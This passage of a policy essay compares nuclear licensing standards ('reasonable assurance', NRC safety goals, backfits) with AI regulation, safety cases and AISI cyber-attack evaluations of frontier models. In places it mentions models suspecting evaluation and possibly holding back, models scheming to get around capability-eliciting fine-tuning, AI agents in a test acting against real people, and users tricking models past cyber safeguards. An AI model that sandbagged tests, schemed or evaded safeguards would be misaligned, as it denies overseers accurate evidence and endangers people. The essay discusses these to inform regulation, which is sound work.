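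The 0.1% is a fraction of another risk, so the resulting probabilities are far smaller than 0.1%. If about 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, the goal for prompt deaths is 5 in 10 million a year. If the yearly risk of cancer death is about 2 in 1,000, the cancer goal is 2 in a million a year.

The other number that AI researchers often cite is a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000, meaning one accident that badly damages the fuel per 10,000 years of reactor operation. A fleet of about ninety reactors would have roughly one such accident a century. Core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment held and little radiation escaped.

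To check a plant against the health goals, an analyst multiplies its chance of core damage by the chance that the damage would release radioactive material and kill a given neighbour. A plant with exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage meets the goal for prompt deaths if an average neighbour's chance of dying promptly, given core damage, is at most 1 in 200. For fatal cancer, the limit is about 1 in 50. The core damage figure is useful because engineers can estimate it without modelling winds, evacuations and the health effects of radiation, but it is a substitute for the health risks the NRC ultimately cares about.

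Neither figure is the statutory test for a licence. The Commission included a core-melt figure in a trial policy in 1983, left it out of the 1986 goals and later accepted it as a subsidiary benchmark. Designers of new reactors must submit a risk assessment, and NRC staff compare the results with the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. But a plant that meets the benchmark must still satisfy the engineering rules described earlier to get a licence.

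### How AI researchers use the numbers

Wasil and colleagues write that plants "must" keep the risk of fatalities from reactor accidents below 0.1%, and that designs must show a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 years. They partly correct the first claim in a footnote, which says the 0.1% is relative to other risks, but they still present both figures as requirements. Hastings-Woodhouse repeats the claim about core damage.

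Miotti makes a larger mistake by writing that a developer must show that a reactor has a less than 0.1% chance of increasing cancer risks for nearby residents. The NRC's goal limits the size of the increase, whereas Miotti's version limits the chance of any increase. A plant certain to add a cancer risk of 1 in a million a year would therefore fail Miotti's test despite meeting the NRC's goal. The test would also allow a plant with a 0.09% chance of multiplying everyone's cancer risk by ten, even though the expected increase would be about eight times the NRC's limit.

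These errors leave part of the argument intact. Reactor applicants do carry the burden of proof, so anyone who wants AI developers to carry it can fairly cite the precedent. The precedent is weaker for the rest of Wasil and colleagues' scheme, in which a regulator sets a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe and the developer has to prove that it stays below that limit. American reactor owners have never had to do quite that. The scheme may still be good, but its supporters need to defend it on other grounds, including that such probabilities can be estimated for AI.

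These researchers may not want to copy how the NRC has used its safety goals. The goals made it harder to justify filters on containment vents after Fukushima, and an AI developer that met a similar numerical goal could use it to resist further safeguards.

Even correct numbers are hard to transfer from nuclear power to AI. The NRC's health goals concern the risk to one person living near a plant, while Wasil and colleagues' category of losing control of AI includes events that could kill everyone. Suppose a limit of 1 in 100,000 for that category is yearly and the event does kill everyone. Each person then runs a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is twenty times what the NRC's goal for prompt deaths allows a reactor's neighbour, even though the limit is a tenth of the core damage benchmark.

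The AI thresholds don't match one another either. Raman and colleagues call the risk intolerable when a model raises an attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points. Such a model could meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the yearly chance of disaster only if attackers used it for an attempt less than once in 25,000 years. A regulator would need a forecast of attackers' behaviour to convert between the two thresholds, because the first measures a model's capability and the second measures how often disasters happen.

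Little of the wider literature on AI and nuclear technology deals with licensing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four groups. Three concern the early history of nuclear technology, international security, and international institutions and agreements. The fourth, on domestic safety regulation, is relatively new and covers auditing, liability, incident reporting and affirmative safety. Hatz calls affirmative safety a cornerstone of modern nuclear regulation and describes it, much as Wasil and colleagues do, as keeping risks below predetermined thresholds. Her search terms included "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", so she may have missed some work on reactor licensing.

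In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use the NRC as a model for approving AI releases, alongside the US regulators of aviation and medicines. They cite the separate permits for building and operating a reactor and the accident-prevention features the NRC requires. Both are parts of the licensing process and could be combined with almost any standard of confidence.

### "Reasonable assurance" in California

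Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in February 2024. It applied to the most expensive models and aimed to prevent catastrophes such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists at least nine amended versions between March and August, and the required degree of confidence changed across these versions.

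An early version of the bill, described in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, let a developer make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Later versions used "reasonable assurance" instead. In the summer, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing a "limited duty exemption" for developers of models that qualified as safe and requiring outside audits from 2028. By July, the bill required every covered developer to write a safety and security protocol with enough testing to provide reasonable assurance that its model would not cause a catastrophe.

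Opponents complained that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause catastrophic harm, which researchers at Caltech called virtually impossible. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* answered that under the bill's definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty". The AEC had answered similarly in 1973, when Nader's side read "assure" as a promise of certainty. The bill's definition ruled out that extreme reading but gave developers no numerical target, and California had no body of regulations like the NRC's to supply the detail.

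In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, made the more practical objection that the bill would let the state sue a company for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry with known best practices, but working out those practices in AI safety still required original research. Its own safety policy had taken months to draft, and applying it to a first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. The company feared that officials would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes.

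Anthropic proposed that companies design and publish their own protocols, with the state mostly policing whether they are honest about them. If a catastrophe occurred, the quality of a company's protocol would help a court decide whether it had exercised "reasonable care". Developers would be free to learn from experience, and the threat of liability would push them to be careful. But that threat is weaker when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth, and it does not stop a company that is sincerely overconfident. The AEC had also applied its standard to reactors long before the industry was mature, starting with provisional findings.

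In August the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in the bill. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the changes followed Anthropic's suggestions. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now halfway between Anthropic's version and the original, and that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain of this.

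In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard" than reasonable assurance. The two also concern different things, since reasonable assurance is about how strong the evidence of safety is and reasonable care is about how the developer behaves. If a company runs the best available tests of whether its model can help with biological weapons and the results are ambiguous, it has not obtained reasonable assurance. It may still have taken reasonable care, if a careful developer in its position would have released the model.

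The gap was narrower in the final bill than this example suggests. A developer's tests still had to establish that the risk of catastrophe was not unreasonable, and a careful developer might have had to hold back a model it did not understand. According to Mowshowitz, the Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a developer that was not taking reasonable care, even before any harm occurred. But civil penalties now generally required actual harm or an imminent risk.

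The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their uses, so he was not ruling on either standard of confidence.

Nobody appears to have traced the bill's phrase to nuclear law. Anthropic's July letter criticizes the requirement at length but never mentions reactors. "Reasonable assurance" is also a standard term in financial auditing, so the shared wording is weak evidence that the phrase came from nuclear law. Even the July version of the bill lacked the central feature of nuclear licensing, because developers did not need a state agency to find a model safe before releasing it.

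### The position in late 2026

After the veto, Newsom convened academics and industry experts to develop a new framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53, the bill that followed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that it relied on "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the thresholds. It does not specify how confident they must be that a model stays below those thresholds.

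New York has taken a similar approach. From January 2027, its RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A published framework may help outsiders catch a company that breaks its own rules, but neither requirement specifies how confident developers must be that their models are safe, or how much evidence they need.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for considerably more than the company accepted in 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions can act. A passage quoted on Hacker News, apparently from that essay, calls for frontier models to be technically tested and audited, as aeroplanes are, and for their release to be blocked or reversed if they "do not meet high standards of safety". A power to block releases would let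 officials act before any harm occurred, whereas Anthropic's July letter had wanted to confine such early action mostly to cases of dishonesty and imminent catastrophe.

Of the measures discussed here that governments have adopted or that company leaders support, this comes closest to nuclear licensing. But "high standards" describes the required level of safety only loosely, and the passage does not specify how much confidence is required or who must prove what. An applicant that cannot show the NRC reasonable assurance does not get a licence. If officials had to show that an AI model was unsafe before blocking it, its developer could release it even if the evidence was inconclusive.

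## An AI safety case judged by the nuclear standard

Lawmakers have not specified how confident an AI developer must be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify how confident a developer could honestly be. It starts from a template for cyber misuse (the use of a model to attack computer systems) that Arthur Goemans and colleagues published in 2024. The template is an inability argument, which rests on the claim that the model is not capable enough to do the harm. The paper expands part of the template with hypothetical details, so its figures illustrate the method and don't measure the safety of any real model.

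### What the safety case claims

The top claim is that "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It depends on two subclaims. One is that the model would not give attackers extra help with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The evidence is mostly test scores, such as one in which the model did no better than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" on a set of tasks about software flaws.

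The other subclaim is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring for such attacks after release. In the expanded version, monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company takes the model offline within one more day, for a total of seven days. According to the template, no past novel attack cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, so an AI-enabled one won't either. Half of this "inability" argument therefore relies on a quick response to capabilities that the developer failed to foresee.

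The timetable works only if each step follows the last without delay. The $1 billion figure also counts losses from the moment of detection, so it leaves out any damage done before then. Barrett and colleagues list a related "defeater", safety engineers' term for such a doubt: novel attacks made without AI have gone undetected for many weeks. They also cite evidence that managers under pressure to keep a product online may not follow the shutdown protocol, in which case a successful rehearsal proves little.

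### From doubts to a number

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. An assessor first checks that the logic holds, then looks for defeaters, and finally judges whether the remaining doubts are tolerable. A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, however high its probability. The assessor should assign a probability to an argument only if it is sound.

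For the seven-day claim, they assumed these probabilities:

| Step | Evidence supports the claim | Side-claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Steps follow without delay | – | 0.8 |

A side-claim is an assumption that links evidence to a conclusion, for example that the shutdown rehearsal resembled a real emergency. Multiplying all seven numbers gives 17% confidence in the seven-day limit. The more cautious "sum of doubts" method adds up how far each number falls short of 1, then subtracts that total from 1. The total here is 1.5, so the result is negative and the assessor rounds it up to zero.

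Multiplication is right only if the seven parts are independent. The sum of doubts works however the parts are related, because the chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum also assumes independence. The cautious method is therefore more useful than they suggest, because the three steps may well share a budget and a team and so tend to fail together.

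A developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts to reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim by either method. A full safety case is much larger, and if it had fifty parts, each would need about 99.9% confidence.

Some invented numbers illustrate how doubt about a safety case affects risk. If the case depends on five independent subclaims, each held with 95% confidence, confidence in the whole is only about 77%. Suppose, more generously, that the whole argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1%. The resulting risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, five times a target of 1 in 10,000. To meet the target, the developer would have to cut the chance of error to 1% or show that an error would be less dangerous. The second option matters because an argument can be wrong without leading to disaster. At Oyster Creek, a shell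 that missed its thickness criterion might still have held, and a model that gives attackers some help may still cause no catastrophe.

The scores are low partly because of the method. Every added claim lowers the total, so a thorough safety case scores lower than a sketchy one. The arithmetic also assumes that every part must hold. If a developer had two independent arguments for the same conclusion, each 80% likely to succeed, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 96%. Defence in depth at a reactor relies on the same reasoning. Barrett and colleagues suggest exploring such arguments, though truly independent ones are hard to find when most of the evidence comes from testing one model.

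### Where the probabilities come from

Some inputs are forecasts of human behaviour, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable product. Such forecasts usually come from the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and access to consult human experts, so they assigned professional roles to fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The copies gave estimates for up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close together.

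They tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that its probabilities matched the frequency of events more closely than the site's own forecasts did. They also asked it about eight defeaters in the original template. It rated seven as 62% to 73% likely to hold, and gave a 19% probability to models scheming and getting around the fine-tuning meant to reveal their abilities. Ten repeat runs gave similar answers.

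Repeatability helps a regulator check a developer's figures, but repeatable estimates can still be wrong, because fifty copies of one model share its blind spots. The wording is also a problem. The panel gave 69% to "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed", but it is unclear what would make that estimate right or wrong.

Barrett and colleagues end up close to the NRC's position. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than as absolute levels of confidence. In interviews they cite, thirteen of nineteen safety practitioners had negative views of quantitative confidence methods and one had a positive view. They think a detailed shared understanding between developers and regulators may be the most realistic goal. At Oyster Creek, the NRC likewise refused to turn reasonable assurance into a percentage and relied on technical judgement,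 though it had more to base that judgement on.

### The nuclear questions

A licensing board would start with the level of protection, which this safety case doesn't define. Its top claim depends on the word "unacceptable". Barrett and colleagues suggest a definition with the numbers left blank: a risk is unacceptable if there is more than an X% chance of losing over $Y billion, or more than Z in a million lives. Adequate protection isn't defined by a number either, but engineers at Oyster Creek had a specific figure to argue about, 0.736 inch of steel. The $1 billion limit could serve the same purpose here if someone justified it and added a matching limit for non-financial harms.

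There are also no detailed rules that developers can normally prove safety by following. Makers of car electronics and aircraft software have engineering standards that set how much checking a given risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so each developer decides when it has done enough. The companies' own criteria only partly fill the gap. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. This criterion is specific enough to argue about, but it defines a level of danger and doesn't specify what evidence would show that a model is safe to release.

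Some safety engineers would oppose writing a rulebook. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to a proposal to turn AI safety cases into fixed standards. Safety cases come from a British tradition that began in the nuclear industry in 1965. The regulator sets goals, and the operator argues that its particular system meets them. American reactor licensing relies much more on prescriptive rules, so an AI safety case held to the American standard would lack the regulations that reactor licensing there mostly depends on.

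Operating experience is also limited. Oyster Creek's owners could point to fourteen years of measurements that barely changed. A new model has no record, and a developer who relies on its predecessor's record to argue that it is harmless may be badly wrong. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether several OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished.

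AI systems already have some independent reviewers. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to look for flaws in every safety case, because the people who build one are trying to show that their system is safe. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch. For AI, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. AISI saw the same model compromise a network built to resist attack. These findings may be compatible, since the test environments differed, but they would support different safety cases. The NRC has the authority to decide between conflicting findings and to refuse a licence, whereas AISI is a research organisation inside a government department and has no such power.

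### How long the evidence lasts

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved its hardest simulation, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and, unlike the April network, no deliberately planted way in. Designing, building and securing it took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

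| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't establish that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a defended company.

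This evidence greatly weakens an inability argument, though, because that argument has to hold "even absent safeguards", which is the condition AISI tested. A developer could reply that a realistic setting includes defenders. Under the NRC's sequence of proof, the evidence would easily be enough to require the applicant to respond, and the applicant would need new tests to do so.

OpenAI has in effect given up the inability argument for these models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it later gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch. Its case now has to rest on safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate alone gives little assurance because an attacker can try again. If each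 attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would more likely than not succeed. This calculation is only illustrative, since real attempts are not independent and monitoring may catch a persistent user.

Even a recent test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model often suspected it was under evaluation. The inspections at Oyster Creek did not have this problem, because steel cannot respond to being inspected. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whatever it suspected, but one that fails may be incapable or may have held back. This ambiguity weakens an inability argument, which consists largely of failures.

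### A hazard found after release

Suppose a developer releases a model based on a good safety case, and six months later somebody finds that the model can do something the case ruled out. In nuclear terms, any fix is a backfit. No regulator has applied the NRC's steps for classifying backfits to AI, but they would sort the possible fixes roughly as follows.

| Discovery | Fix | Does cost count? |
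|---|---|---|
| An update has disabled a misuse filter that the developer promised to run | Restore it | No: compliance |
| Users can get past the safeguards and break into hardened networks | Better safeguards, or withdrawal | No: needed for adequate protection |
| The regulator decides that the accepted level of harm was too high | Whatever the new level requires | No: redefinition |
| Misuse is within the accepted level, but a second monitor would catch more of it | Add the monitor | Yes |

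The scheme depends on an accepted level of harm. Without one, a developer can describe almost any fix as an optional improvement. The Union of Concerned Scientists feared this in 1989, even though the NRC had regulations to settle routine cases.

Backfits would be easier than at a reactor in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once without any construction. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can keep running old copies even after a regulator orders a change. A regulator who wanted to be able to require backfits would have to decide whether to allow publication before the weights were released.

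Deadlines would also need to be shorter. The NRC saw no imminent threat after Fukushima and gave plants nearly five years to make the changes it ordered. Years of delay would be hard to defend for a model that can compromise a network in 15 hours. AISI was stricter after AI agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people, an incident it reported in August 2026. It paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs them (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Withdrawing a product with paying customers costs far more than pausing a test programme, which makes the doubt about managers and the shutdown protocol serious. Barrett and colleagues suggest having an independent authority oversee the decision to withdraw.

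Cost-blind rules fit cyber risk less well than reactor risk in one respect. Under *Maine Yankee*, the public's need for electricity cannot make a reactor safer. But a model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, so withdrawing it might increase the risk the regulator wants to reduce. The regulator could count this benefit without lowering the standard, because it is part of measuring safety. The developer should still have to show that defenders gain more than attackers, since every company will be tempted to assume it.

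### Objections and replies

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives soon. The 99.3% figure and the pace of the AISI results give his view some support. But he is predicting what companies will do, and a nuclear regulator would respond by refusing a licence to any applicant who could not make the case. Anyone who proposes the standard for AI should accept that it may amount to a ban on some models.

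Greenblatt also thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. They share his worry about documents that merely confirm what the developer has already decided, which they say engineers have long called "paper safety".

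They complain that AI researchers have borrowed the term without enough of the method. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, they argue, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". AI safety cases mostly report what testers failed to find just before release. They also criticize the cyber template for attaching evidence to the claim about novel attacks without an argument to connect them, a gap that Barrett and colleagues had partly filled by adding side-claims. The broader criticism is sound, but careful decisions during development may do less to establish safety for AI than for engines. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave, whereas developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Decisions made during training can still help, for instance by limiting what a model learns about weapons,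 and would give the developer evidence beyond a list of failed attacks.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, says that the companies' existing safety frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A company can answer that its framework treats doubt as a reason for caution, and OpenAI did treat its model as Critical when it could not rule out that level. But it still released the model, with stronger safeguards. Because OpenAI was no longer confident that the model lacked Critical capabilities, it had to be confident in the safeguards, and MIRI's objection applies to that confidence too.

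The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf accepts nuclear-style regulation for AI but criticises how AI companies use the comparison. The comparison can appeal to a company because it conveys the importance of the company's product without requiring the company to meet a reactor owner's burden of proof. Khlaaf and the nuclear safety specialist Sofia Guerra also warn that AI's demand for energy is weakening nuclear regulation. If they are right, an AI regulator who copied the NRC's current practice could adopt standards that were loosened to power data centres. It would be safer to borrow from the statute and the older decisions, and to check whether each recent change rests on better evidence or only on a wish for more electricity.

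Others think nuclear regulation was too strict from the start. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, the engineer Jack Devanney blames regulation for making a safe source of energy unaffordable. He singles out the principle that radiation exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable". This principle has no natural stopping point, because whenever nuclear power gets cheaper, plant owners can afford more precautions. When nuclear power is too expensive, people burn more coal, and the pollution kills some of them. In 1987, Judge Williams raised a similar worry about severe energy shortages. An overly strict AI regulator could do comparable harm by delaying medical research or keeping good security tools from defenders.

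The Backfit Rule already addresses part of Devanney's case, since improvements beyond adequate protection must justify their cost. The rest draws on decades of reactor operation, in which accidents have killed far fewer people than air pollution from fossil fuels has. That record is a good reason to reconsider an old precaution at a reactor. Developers of frontier models have no comparable record yet, and they may never have time to build one because a new and more capable model comes out every few months.
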